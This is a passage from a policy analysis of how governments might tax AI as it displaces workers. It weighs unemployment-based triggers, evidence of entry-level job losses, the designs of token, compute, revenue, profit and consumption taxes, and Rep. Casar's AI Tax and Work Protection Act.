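If two-thirds of displaced workers always gave up looking, as in this example, AI would have to displace 15 of the original 100 people to bring the unemployment rate to 10%, 25 to match the April 2020 rate, and 42 to match the 1933 rate. Two-thirds is only an illustration, and the true share could be far smaller. But the unemployment rate already leaves out many people who want a job. In October 2026, there were 6.0 million of them, compared with 7.1 million people who counted as unemployed. Including them would raise that month's rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%.

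The unemployment rate can also miss people who can't get the work they trained for because of AI. A programmer who loses her job and delivers food for a few hours a week is employed under the bureau's definition. A graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university without looking further is outside the labor force.

The unemployment rate can fall even when employers are cutting jobs. In November 2026, employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). This isn't evidence of AI displacement, since retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force, but it does make a falling rate weak evidence that displaced people are finding work.

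An AI tax that depended on the unemployment rate alone could also begin in an ordinary recession, when governments usually try to avoid raising taxes. Unemployment reached about 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and 14.8% in the pandemic, and AI had nothing to do with either. Relying on one survey is also risky because data collection can be interrupted. The bureau collected no household data for October 2025, during the government shutdown.

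### The other signals

Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labor market. It acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, so it also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. It sets no thresholds for these, so the framework doesn't specify what should happen if the labor share collapses while unemployment stays at 5%.

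Participation, the share of adults in the labor force, would reflect the four people in the example who stopped looking. It was 61.9% in October 2026 and had changed little since January. But participation tends to fall as the population ages, even without AI. Underemployment includes people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work or because their employer has cut their hours. There were 4.8 million of them in October, 339,000 more than the month before.

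Wages currently look worse than employment. Rainey reports that hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less. A burst of inflation can cause this as easily as AI can, so a trigger based on wages would have to distinguish between the two causes.

The labor share matters most to the case for new taxes, because the government loses revenue when income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) put it at a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. The Anthropic Institute's model starts from 60% because it uses a different measure. A law that used the labor share as a trigger would have to name the exact statistic, because these two figures differ by 7 percentage points, more than the 4-point fall in the model's "substantial" scenario, from 60% to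 56%.

That fall of four points in four years would nearly match the decline in the US labor share over the four decades after 1980, and unemployment would be only 4.6%. The labor share could therefore show a change that doesn't appear in the unemployment rate. It also tends to rise early in a recession, because profits usually fall faster than wages. A rule that required both high unemployment and a falling labor share would therefore be less likely to start the tax in a recession that AI didn't cause. That could still happen, since the labor share fell after 2009 while unemployment was still high.

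Better data would help with all of these signals. Anthropic wants the government to give statistical agencies more money, create a small unit to track AI's effects by sector, and require AI developers, including Anthropic, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforce. These reports would fill an important gap, because the household survey records whether people have lost their jobs but not whether AI now does the work.

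### Evidence of job loss so far

Researchers have not found economy-wide job loss from AI. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet (Fortune, 2026). The best evidence of harm concerns people just starting their careers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative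 to the others.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people.

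About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and something other than AI may have caused part of the rest, so the figure does not measure the share of entry-level jobs that AI destroyed. Some economists blame the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which could have hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

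They also report evidence that weakens their case. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Interest rates alone do not easily explain the age pattern or the difference between automating and assisting uses of AI, so AI probably accounts for some of the gap.

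Two economists at Anthropic looked at unemployment instead, in a 2026 study that the company also cites in its framework. They compared the quarter of workers whose jobs involve the most tasks that AI already does, judging partly by how people use Claude, with the 30% whose jobs show no such use. The difference in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since late 2022. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so they might have missed a smaller effect.

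They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such decline. This is consistent with the payroll data. Young people who don't get hired may stay in another job, study or leave the labor force, so hiring can slow without changing the unemployment rate. The same economists calculated that if every worker in the most exposed tenth of jobs were laid off, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, still below the April 2020 peak.

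Other careful studies find little effect. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, examined several labor market outcomes using five measures of exposure to AI and got similar results with all five (EIG 2025). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study among those that show no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

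Another way to measure displacement is to count the announced layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The total would have to be very large to noticeably change the national unemployment rate. For example, 200,000 such layoffs would add about 0.12 percentage points to the rate if all of those people were still looking for work.

These attributions are weak evidence because they can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. Executives who hired too many people or whose sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI investment, so that AI causes the layoffs without doing the workers' jobs. Other employers have reason not to mention AI because they fear bad publicity. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that employers never advertise, where payroll data suggest most of the effect has been. A tax based on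 what employers said about AI would give them a reason to attribute fewer layoffs to it.

### Acting early or waiting

If the tax begins only after unemployment passes its historical peak, it will have raised no money by then. Congress would have to choose a tax base and pass a law, and the tax authority would need time to write rules, while tens of millions of people needed support. Amodei complains in his essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to vastly more capable systems in that time.

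Anthropic recognizes this kind of delay elsewhere in the framework but does not apply the same reasoning to taxes. It warns that the current triggers for extending unemployment benefits "can fire late", and it wants capital accounts to start before disruption is visible because they need years to grow.

Borrowing would cover part of the delay, but Anthropic warns that the United States may enter such a period with large deficits and recent inflation, which would limit how much it could borrow. Money saved in advance could run out quickly. Saving all of a $10 billion annual levy for five years would raise $50 billion, enough to pay 2.5 million people $20,000 each for one year. If unemployment rose from 4% to 14.8%, about 18 million more people would be out of work, and the fund could pay them at that rate for about seven weeks.

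The stronger reason to start early is that a new tax takes time to get right. Officials have to define AI use, companies have to learn to measure it, and courts have to settle disputes. A small levy would let them do this while mistakes did little harm. It might also be easier to pass now, before AI companies become richer and more influential, although companies that expect to pay have reason to resist it at any time.

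One argument for waiting is that unemployment is 4.0% and there is no sign of economy-wide displacement, so an early tax would raise the price of useful AI to address a problem that may never occur. If AI mostly helps people do their jobs, some of the cost would fall on the workers the tax was supposed to protect. Congress might also spend the early revenue on something else, leaving nothing for displaced workers later.

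Lawmakers also know too little to choose a good tax. Amodei makes a similar argument about safety laws, which he thought in 2023 and 2024 could impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks if written in advance. A tax on tokens could similarly become outdated if companies changed how they sold AI. Waiting would let Congress see whether the profits go to AI developers, chipmakers or the businesses that use AI, and then tax whoever had gained.

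How long Congress can wait depends on how much warning it gets. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios look much alike until the end of 2027 and then diverge. In the extreme scenario, this leaves about two years between the first clear signs and unemployment of nearly 12%. Two years might be enough to pass and introduce a tax if Congress acted on those signs, but not if it waited for unemployment to set a record.

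Congress could instead pass a law now that starts the tax later. Some members have already drafted bills that tie a tax rate or another response to unemployment. If mass displacement never came, such a law would cost very little. But the tax would start automatically only if a trigger were met, so lawmakers would have to choose the trigger carefully. One based only on a record unemployment rate might not be met even in the extreme scenario. A small tax that began immediately would need no trigger, but it would fall on AI use that has so far displaced few people.

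## What could be taxed

Whether an AI tax starts now or waits for a trigger, Congress has to decide what to tax. The main option not on Anthropic's list is a tax on company profits, which the federal government already collects.

Two surveys from October 2026 cover the current range of designs. One is *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, which Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur wrote for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The other is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center. It lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers that automate, and five general tax reforms. Ramzanali deliberately recommends none of them. Patel has been more critical, complaining with Gordon in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing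 over which AI tax to adopt before deciding what it is for.

| Tax base | Tax due | Who would file | Existing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, flat charge | Rate × number of tokens | AI company, or the cloud company that runs the model | Usage logs |
| Tokens, percentage | Rate × price per token × number of tokens | The same | Customer bills |
| Computing power | Rate × hours of chip use, or rate × price of chips | Data center operators or chip importers | Cloud usage logs, purchase invoices |
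| AI revenue | Rate × sales of AI products | AI company | Company accounts, which may not separate AI from other sales |
| Profits | Rate × (revenue − deductible costs) | Every corporation | Corporate tax returns |
| Capital gains | Rate × (sale price − purchase price) | Investors | Brokers' reports |
| Consumption | Rate × household spending | Retailers, or nearly every business | State sales tax returns |

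### Tokens

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. Wamhoff and colleagues grant that this could make a token tax fairly easy to run, but they object that each company decides what a token is. A program called a tokenizer splits text into words and pieces of words using a vocabulary the developer chose, so two developers' tokenizers will often split the same sentence differently.

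Suppose model A splits a prompt into 1,000 tokens and model B splits it into 1,400. A business sends the prompt a million times, and the company behind either model would charge $5,000 in total.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a million prompts | 1 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Flat tax of $0.50 per million tokens | $500 | $700 |
| Tax of 10% of the price | $500 | $500 |

The flat tax is 40% higher on model B for the same work. Model B's developer could lower it by adopting a vocabulary with longer tokens and charging more for each one. This wouldn't lower the percentage tax, which depends only on the bill. The percentage tax is the same for both models here because their bills are equal. If both companies charged $5 per million tokens, model B's customer would pay $7,000, and the percentage tax would be $700.

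The actual gap between tokenizers is smaller than this for English and far larger for some other languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) compares tokenizers on identical texts. The highest token count was 1.22 times the lowest for English, at most 1.21 times for any programming language, and more than five times for Tamil and Khmer. With one tokenizer, Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English to express the same content, so a flat tax per token would charge a Tamil speaker 7.65 times as much for the same question.

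A flat charge would also be the same for cheap and expensive models. At $0.50 per million tokens, it would add 2% to the price of a model that sells for $25 per million and 500% to the price of one that sells for $0.10. The proportional increase would be largest for cheap models, including those that businesses use for simple, high-volume tasks.

Every tokenizer produces an exact count, so an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* went too far in doubting that anyone could work out "what one token is". The difficulty is that token counts aren't comparable between companies, but a percentage tax doesn't require comparable counts.

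Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose the percentage version. They worry that companies would report fewer tokens than they sold, or hide the reasoning tokens that a model produces before it answers. They would have the cloud company that runs the model keep independent logs. If the cloud company could not verify the count, the AI company would pay a "norm" rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this last resort would work today, because the other methods still need research.

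Most of these measures are necessary only for a flat charge. With a percentage tax, officials could compare the AI company's return with what its customers paid, as they do for a sales tax. A company that left billed tokens off its return would also have to hide the revenue, even though its business customers were deducting the same payments as expenses.

The easier way to avoid a percentage tax on token prices is to charge for something else. A company could sell a monthly subscription, bill for each completed task, or offer cheap tokens with an expensive support contract. A free chatbot that earns money from advertising has no token price. If Congress extended the tax to all of these, it would be taxing AI revenue rather than tokens.

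Ramzanali includes a token tax among his options, next to a separate tax on AI revenue, but Wamhoff and colleagues doubt that taxing tokens is straightforward if companies control the measurement. Gordon and Patel object that even if every company counted tokens identically, the tax would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike, and its cost could spread through the economy because businesses use AI to make other things. A percentage tax largely solves the measurement problem, but keeping the cost off production would require exempting businesses, including the employers who replace workers.

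### Computing power

A tax on computing power could apply to each hour a chip runs, each arithmetic operation it performs, or its purchase price. The tax would be hard to evade because large data centers are conspicuous, and cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether they use it to train models or to run them.

The weakness of taxing operations is that the tax base shrinks as AI gets more efficient. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the operations this takes, a tax on operations also falls by half, even though the model replaces just as much human work. They argue that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a flat charge per token, but they define their tax as a percentage of the price, so it would fall too if competition forced the developer to pass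 the savings on to customers.

An hourly tax on chips would also favor large companies, because a chip can answer many requests at once. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, on one model, the cost of an output token relative to an input token is 22.5 times as high when the chip is handling one request as when it is handling 70. A small host with few customers would therefore pay far more tax per answer than a large one with steady traffic.

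Economists object to taxing computing power mainly because it is an input to production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The tax would discourage companies from building data centers, and they could avoid it by building in Canada and serving American customers from there. Gordon and Patel add that it would discourage the training that improves models. Unless Congress wrote exemptions, the tax would also apply to weather forecasts and drug research that run on the same chips and displace no workers.

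### Revenue and profits

An AI company with $50 billion of revenue and $50 billion of costs would owe nothing under a 21% tax on profits. A 3% tax on revenue would raise $1.5 billion, and the company would lose that amount unless it raised its prices or cut its costs.

Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They may pay little for some time after they become profitable, because American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. A company with $10 billion in taxable profit and at least $8 billion in past losses would pay 21% of $2 billion, which is $420 million.

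A revenue tax has the opposite fault, because it falls most heavily on companies with low profit margins. The Tax Foundation gives the example of a company with €100 of revenue and €85 of costs. A 3% revenue tax takes €3, which is a fifth of its €15 profit. If its costs were only €40, the same €3 would be a twentieth of its profit. A firm that resells another company's model on a thin margin could owe more in tax than it makes in profit, while the model's developer loses only a small share of its profit.

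Revenue taxes also accumulate when several companies contribute to a product. If a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which sells the finished product for $200, a 3% tax on each sale comes to $3 + $6 = $9, or 4.5% of the final price. If one company did everything, the tax would be $6. The difference would give companies a reason to merge, or to build AI themselves instead of buying it.

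The simplest way for a company to shrink the tax base is to label AI revenue as something else. For example, a company that sells AI, data storage and consulting under one contract can put a low price on the AI. The base also depends on how accounting rules treat sales through an intermediary. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer's revenue could be $100 or $80 depending on the rules.

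A profits tax needs no definition of AI, and every corporation already files a return for it. But large companies have many ways to reduce taxable profit. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the legal rate of 21%. Part of this difference comes from expensing new data centers, and that part should shrink when the companies build more slowly.

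Moving profits abroad can permanently reduce the tax a company owes. A company can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary for using them. The payments reduce the company's American profit and become the subsidiary's income, which is taxed at the lower rate. In its October 2025 paper, Anthropic described a remedy from David Gamage. The government would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and tax a share of their combined profit based on where the customers are. If the group made $10 billion in profit worldwide and 60% of its sales were in the United States, it would owe American tax on $6 billion, regardless of which subsidiary owned the model.

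Congress could also tax only unusually high profits. Korinek and Lockwood recommend building the capacity to tax economic rents, which are returns above what a company needs to make an activity worthwhile. If investors who would have accepted $8 billion a year on a $100 billion investment receive $30 billion a year, the rent is $22 billion a year. A tax on that $22 billion wouldn't have stopped them from investing. Possible sources of rent in AI include monopoly power and datasets that nobody can reproduce.

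In practice, officials would have to guess what return investors needed. AI is a risky business, so a return that looks excessive at the one company that succeeded may have been necessary to persuade people to fund ten. Gordon and Patel agree that a tax on true windfalls would not reduce investment or AI use, but they say such windfalls are hard to tax and substantial revenue may be years away. A windfall tax therefore suits a government that expects enormous AI profits and can wait for them.

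### Capital gains

AI could make shareholders rich long before AI companies report a profit, since share prices reflect the profits investors expect. A capital gains tax would apply to some of this wealth, but only when people sell their shares. A founder who paid $1 million for shares now worth $1 billion owes nothing while she keeps them, and she can borrow against them to pay for whatever she wants. If she sells, she owes about $238 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%. If she keeps them until she dies, her heirs can sell at once and owe no income tax on the gain from her lifetime, under a rule called step-up in basis.

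Because of these rules, a higher rate would be least effective against the people with the largest gains, who have the least need to sell. It would also encourage investors to keep shares they would otherwise sell to buy better investments. Wamhoff and colleagues describe proposals to address these problems by taxing gains on publicly traded shares every year, whether or not the owner sells. Owners of assets that are harder to value could wait to pay the tax until they sell, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. These assets include shares in private companies, which most leading AI developers have been.

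A capital gains tax would apply to sales of shares in a supermarket chain as well as in an AI company. Gordon and Patel see this breadth as a strength. They would rather raise corporate or capital gains tax rates, or end step-up in basis, than create a tax on AI alone. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI could affect the federal budget over three decades. In every scenario, government debt grew more slowly than it would have without AI, and the difference was largest when workers lost jobs and the gains went to owners.

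In these scenarios, a larger economy outweighs the lower tax on capital, which weakens Anthropic's argument that the government will need new revenue. But debt still rises in all of them, and a better overall budget doesn't guarantee money for displaced workers. In the scenario where gains go to owners, taxing those gains at ordinary income rates would bring debt below its current share of the economy.

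### Consumption in general

A broad consumption tax doesn't require a definition of AI. One kind, the value-added tax (VAT), charges each business on its sales minus its purchases from other businesses. Suppose the software company in the earlier example sells its $200 product to a household, and the developer bought nothing from other businesses. With a 10% VAT, the developer pays $10 on its $100 of sales, and the software company pays $10 on the $100 it added. The total is always 10% of the final price, so the companies can't lower their tax by merging.

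A business can subtract its purchases only if it has invoices for them, so it has a reason to make its suppliers report their sales. An AI company also gains nothing by relabeling its product if the rate is the same for everything. The United States would have to build most of this system from scratch, because only states and localities collect general sales taxes.

A value-added tax (VAT) reaches profits when their owners spend them. It also reaches displaced workers living on savings, who pay no income tax but do pay VAT on most of what they buy. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the burden on them is heavier unless the government returns some of the money. Korinek and Lockwood point to an alternative that taxes each person's income minus net savings at progressive rates. Someone who earned $1 million and saved $700,000 would pay tax on $300,000, at a higher rate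 than someone who spent $30,000. Tax authorities would need records of everyone's saving and borrowing.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks existing kinds of tax are enough. He told Bloomberg Government that he doubts AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to handle, and that a new way of generating income doesn't make taxes on income and consumption obsolete. His point about taxes could be right even if he is wrong about jobs, because a government can pay displaced workers from any source of revenue.

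### How the best base could change as AI advances

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the right tax base depends on who uses the economy's output. In the first of the two stages they describe, which may already have begun, AI replaces more and more workers, but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, which they call hypothetical, AI systems both produce and use a growing share of resources. The systems build data centers and power plants, reinvest the surplus, and generate little human consumption or taxable profit.

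Their argument starts with the government's dependence on wages. Taxes on labor supply about three-quarters of federal revenue by Korinek and Lockwood's count, which includes tax on retirement income, and two-thirds according to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organization RAND. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from Korinek and Lockwood's technical work for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

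maximum = s / (1 + εs)

Here, s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labor receives 60% of income and 18% when it receives 20%. Raising the tax rate on wages cannot make up for the drop, because the formula already uses the rate that raises the most revenue.

In the earlier stage, Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation towards consumption. A token tax on people who buy AI for themselves fits this plan, as does a tax on AI assistants or robot deliveries. Households would buy somewhat less AI and more of other things. They would exempt all sales to businesses, including AI for manufacturing and research, so that businesses could still invest in AI without paying more for it.

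Because of the exemption, their token tax would not fall on employers that replace workers with AI. An employer that pays $20,000 for an AI service to do an $80,000 job would owe nothing, while a student who pays for a chatbot would owe tax. This follows from their goal of raising revenue with the least harm to production. Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax that would remove employers' incentive to choose AI over people, but it cannot do that because they adopt the same exemption for employers.

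It is also unclear why consumers should pay a higher tax rate on AI than on other things. Governments usually keep consumption taxes fairly uniform, partly to avoid worsening the distortions from labor taxes. Korinek and Lockwood argue that this concern matters less as labor becomes less important, so governments could tax digital services more heavily because they are easy to monitor. This argument rests on convenience and supports a modest extra tax at most.

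Consumption taxes would raise much less in the later stage. In an economy that produces $100, of which people consume $80, a 25% tax on consumption raises $20. If AI systems absorb $90 and people consume $10, the same tax raises $2.50, and raising $20 would take a rate of 200%. Korinek and Lockwood think governments might then have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate, for example through taxes on computing hardware. Such a tax would discourage investment, as it would today, but there might be little else to tax.

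A higher tax rate would raise more money at first, but it can raise less later because it slows the growth of what is taxed. Suppose AI systems own $1,000 of hardware that grows by 20% a year. A tax of 15% of its value raises $150 in the first year and leaves the hardware growing by 5% a year. A tax of 5% raises only $50 in the first year but leaves it growing by 15%, and from the fourteenth year it raises more each year than the higher tax. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate depends heavily on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Displaced workers who need money for rent would presumably be less willing than most.

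Anthropic's most severe scenario doesn't distinguish between the two stages. Unemployment could pass its historical peak while people still accounted for nearly all consumption. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, taxing computing power would still be a mistake then, though a consumer token tax would have been reasonable for years.

### AI that is hard to tax

Many people use AI without buying it separately. If a company sells office software for $25 a month, or $30 with an AI assistant, the extra $5 is a sensible measure of its AI revenue. If it stops selling the cheaper version, there is no longer a second price to compare, and the company can claim that the assistant is a free extra. A tax on the whole $30 would also cover the software that isn't AI.

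Token counts would help officials calculate the tax, because the company's servers record tokens even if the customer never sees them. Officials could multiply the count by a standard price for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues propose using norm rates in a similar way when officials cannot verify a company's reports. The standard price would need frequent updates.

The tax could also cover a much wider group of products, as it would under Anthropic's "digital dividends" proposal. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes a dividend that would start as a small cash payment to everyone and could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Ioana Marinescu, an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has suggested funding it with a sales tax. Officials wouldn't have to decide whether a piece of software contained AI, and companies would gain little by hiding their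 use of it. But people would also pay more for films and data storage that displaced no workers, and a supermarket that replaced its planners with AI would pay the tax only if its purchases of digital services were taxable.

A company that builds AI for its own use makes no sale, so a percentage tax on tokens or revenue would collect nothing from it. A bank with its own model could replace thousands of staff without paying the tax, while a small accounting firm that bought the same capability would pay. A flat charge per token would cover the bank if it had to keep logs, and a tax on computing power would cover it without logs. Officials could also estimate what the bank would have paid an outside supplier and tax that amount.

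Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to tax. A cloud company that runs one and charges for it can file the return, but when a business runs one on its own chips, there is no bill, and nobody outside the business has a usage log. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and putting technology on them to monitor their use. That would be a lot of surveillance to collect a small tax. Taxing the chips when someone buys them would be simpler, though it would also hit chips that never run AI.

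A low rate would give businesses less reason to avoid the tax by running their own models. A business that spends $1 million a year on AI would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, which is not enough to pay one engineer to run the models. At 30%, it would save $300,000, and many businesses would probably switch.

To reach services sold from abroad, a tax would have to be based on the customer's location. A tax on American data centers would miss a chatbot that ran on servers in Norway, but a percentage tax on customers' bills could apply to it as it would to an American one. European governments already tax foreign technology companies' revenue this way. According to Tax Foundation Europe's *DST Testimony* (2026), ten countries have introduced digital services taxes, at rates from 1.5% in Poland to 7.5% in Hungary and Turkey, although Hungary has since cut its rate to zero and Turkey to 5%.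 Denmark's tax is on streaming. Austria's and Hungary's are on online advertising, and France's also covers digital platforms and the sale of user data for advertising.

These taxes show that governments can collect revenue from companies based elsewhere, but none of their tax bases was designed for AI. The United States has also threatened tariffs in response, because many of the companies that pay are American. An American tax on AI revenue would apply to Anthropic and its foreign competitors alike, so it would be easier to defend than a tax aimed mainly at foreign firms. It would be hardest to enforce within multinationals. A company could buy AI through an Irish subsidiary and let its American staff use it, so the tax would have to depend on where people use the service, not just on the billing address.

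## Bills in Congress that would tax AI companies

Members of Congress have put forward six main plans to tax AI companies. Representative Greg Casar has introduced one in the House, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly have each introduced one in the Senate. Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Brian Schatz have published or announced plans. All are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Unlike Anthropic's framework, none of the six plans would delay the tax until unemployment reached a record high.

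### A tax that rises with unemployment

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 6 August 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill would put an excise tax on large AI companies and spend the money mainly on public jobs.

Companies would owe the tax if they develop large foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT), sell access to them or modify them, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. Each year, a company would work out its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount:

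- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models processed;
- 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain transactions with affiliated companies.

These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower. The 3% rate on revenue matches the rate in the levy Amodei sketched in May 2025.

The token calculation gives the larger tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. This is unlikely at a company that bills by the token, but it could happen at one that earns its money from advertising on a free chatbot. If such a company processed $8 billion worth of tokens and earned $2 billion from AI services, it would owe $160 million on its tokens instead of $60 million on its revenue. The token calculation therefore taxes free services, which a tax on AI sales would not. Casar's press release describes the tax base more loosely, as the value of the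 tokens that companies sell, and free use would not be taxed if the tax authority read the law that way.

Both rates rise by a formula when unemployment exceeds 5%. The formula is not in PRIA's summary or the press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), so the table uses two assumed formulas for 8% unemployment. The example company has $10 billion of AI revenue and processes tokens worth $11 billion, some of them for free users.

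| Unemployment and tax rates | Tax on tokens | Tax on revenue | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%: rates of 2% and 3% | $220 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 8%, if rates rise in proportion to unemployment: 3.2% and 4.8% | $352 million | $480 million | $480 million |
| 8%, if rates rise one point for each point of unemployment: 5% and 6% | $550 million | $600 million | $600 million |

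The bill uses U-4, a broader unemployment measure than the official rate. U-4 also counts discouraged workers, who want a job and looked for one in the past year but stopped because they believe there is no work for them. In the earlier example of 100 people, where the official rate was 6.25%, U-4 would be 10% if all four people who stopped looking counted as discouraged. But the definition of a discouraged worker is narrow, so U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official rate.

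The tax doesn't depend entirely on this measure, because it takes effect at any level of unemployment. If AI lowered pay without lowering employment, as in one version of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the rates would stay at 2% and 3%, but the tax would raise more money as AI revenue grew.

Tying the tax rates to unemployment has two drawbacks. First, the rates would rise in any recession, including one that AI did not cause. Spending the money on hiring would offset some of the harm to the economy, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Second, the formula could cut funding for the jobs program if the program worked. If unemployment reached 8% and the program hired enough people to bring it back to 5%, the tax rates would fall to their lowest level while the new employees still needed to be paid. The government could avoid this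 shortfall by saving some of the money raised at the higher rates.

For open-weight models, the company that runs the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This would cover the earlier example of a bank that replaces staff with its own AI, if the model was open-weight. But it would be hard to prove why a company used a model. A bank could say it installed one to improve service, then leave jobs unfilled as people retired. Officials would also have to estimate the value of tokens that nobody sold. For other models, the AI supplier would owe the tax however its customers used them. The bill therefore gives businesses a reason to switch to open-weight models, especially for uses they can plausibly describe as helping their staff.

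Casar's office also argues that the tax would save jobs by partly offsetting the tax break for automation. That effect would be small at a rate of 3% or 6%, so the bill would mainly raise money. In the earlier example of the $80,000 worker, automation saves $12,240 a year in payroll tax, while Casar's tax on the $20,000 AI service would be $600 or $1,200.

### Jobs instead of basic income

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would share its initials with the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. Most of the people hired would work for states, cities, tribes, schools, colleges, unions and nonprofits, which would compete for grants to hire them in 17 areas, including child care, housing, health, conservation and local news.

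Under PRIA, these jobs must be full-time, meaning at least 30 hours a week, and a person, not a machine, must do the main duties. Employers must pay at least the applicable minimum wage, provide health coverage comparable to that of federal employees, and offer at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Permanent jobs would get priority. Up to 20% of the fund each year could go to existing training programs. The bill also authorizes $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours.

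If each job cost $70,000 a year with benefits, and a fifth of the money went to training, the $300 million from the company in the table would pay for about 3,400 jobs. At 8% unemployment, its tax would pay for between 5,500 and 6,900 jobs. In today's labor force, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 8% would put about 5.1 million more people out of work. The taxed companies would need very large revenues to fund a program on that scale.

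In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) explains why he would pay for work rather than a basic income. He thinks most Americans want "jobs worth doing", and that supporters of basic income are prepared to tolerate mass unemployment. He sees plenty of useful work, such as caring for the elderly, teaching children and repairing infrastructure. He thinks retraining alone would not be enough, since there may be no jobs to train for. He wants the government to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, changing the tax rate if necessary.

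Amodei also thinks people need purpose as well as money. Casar's approach is probably better for someone who can work and whom a local employer can use. It is worse for someone who is ill, and slower to help someone who needs rent money next month, because organizations have to win grants before they can hire. A displaced accountant who takes a job in child care could also face a large pay cut.

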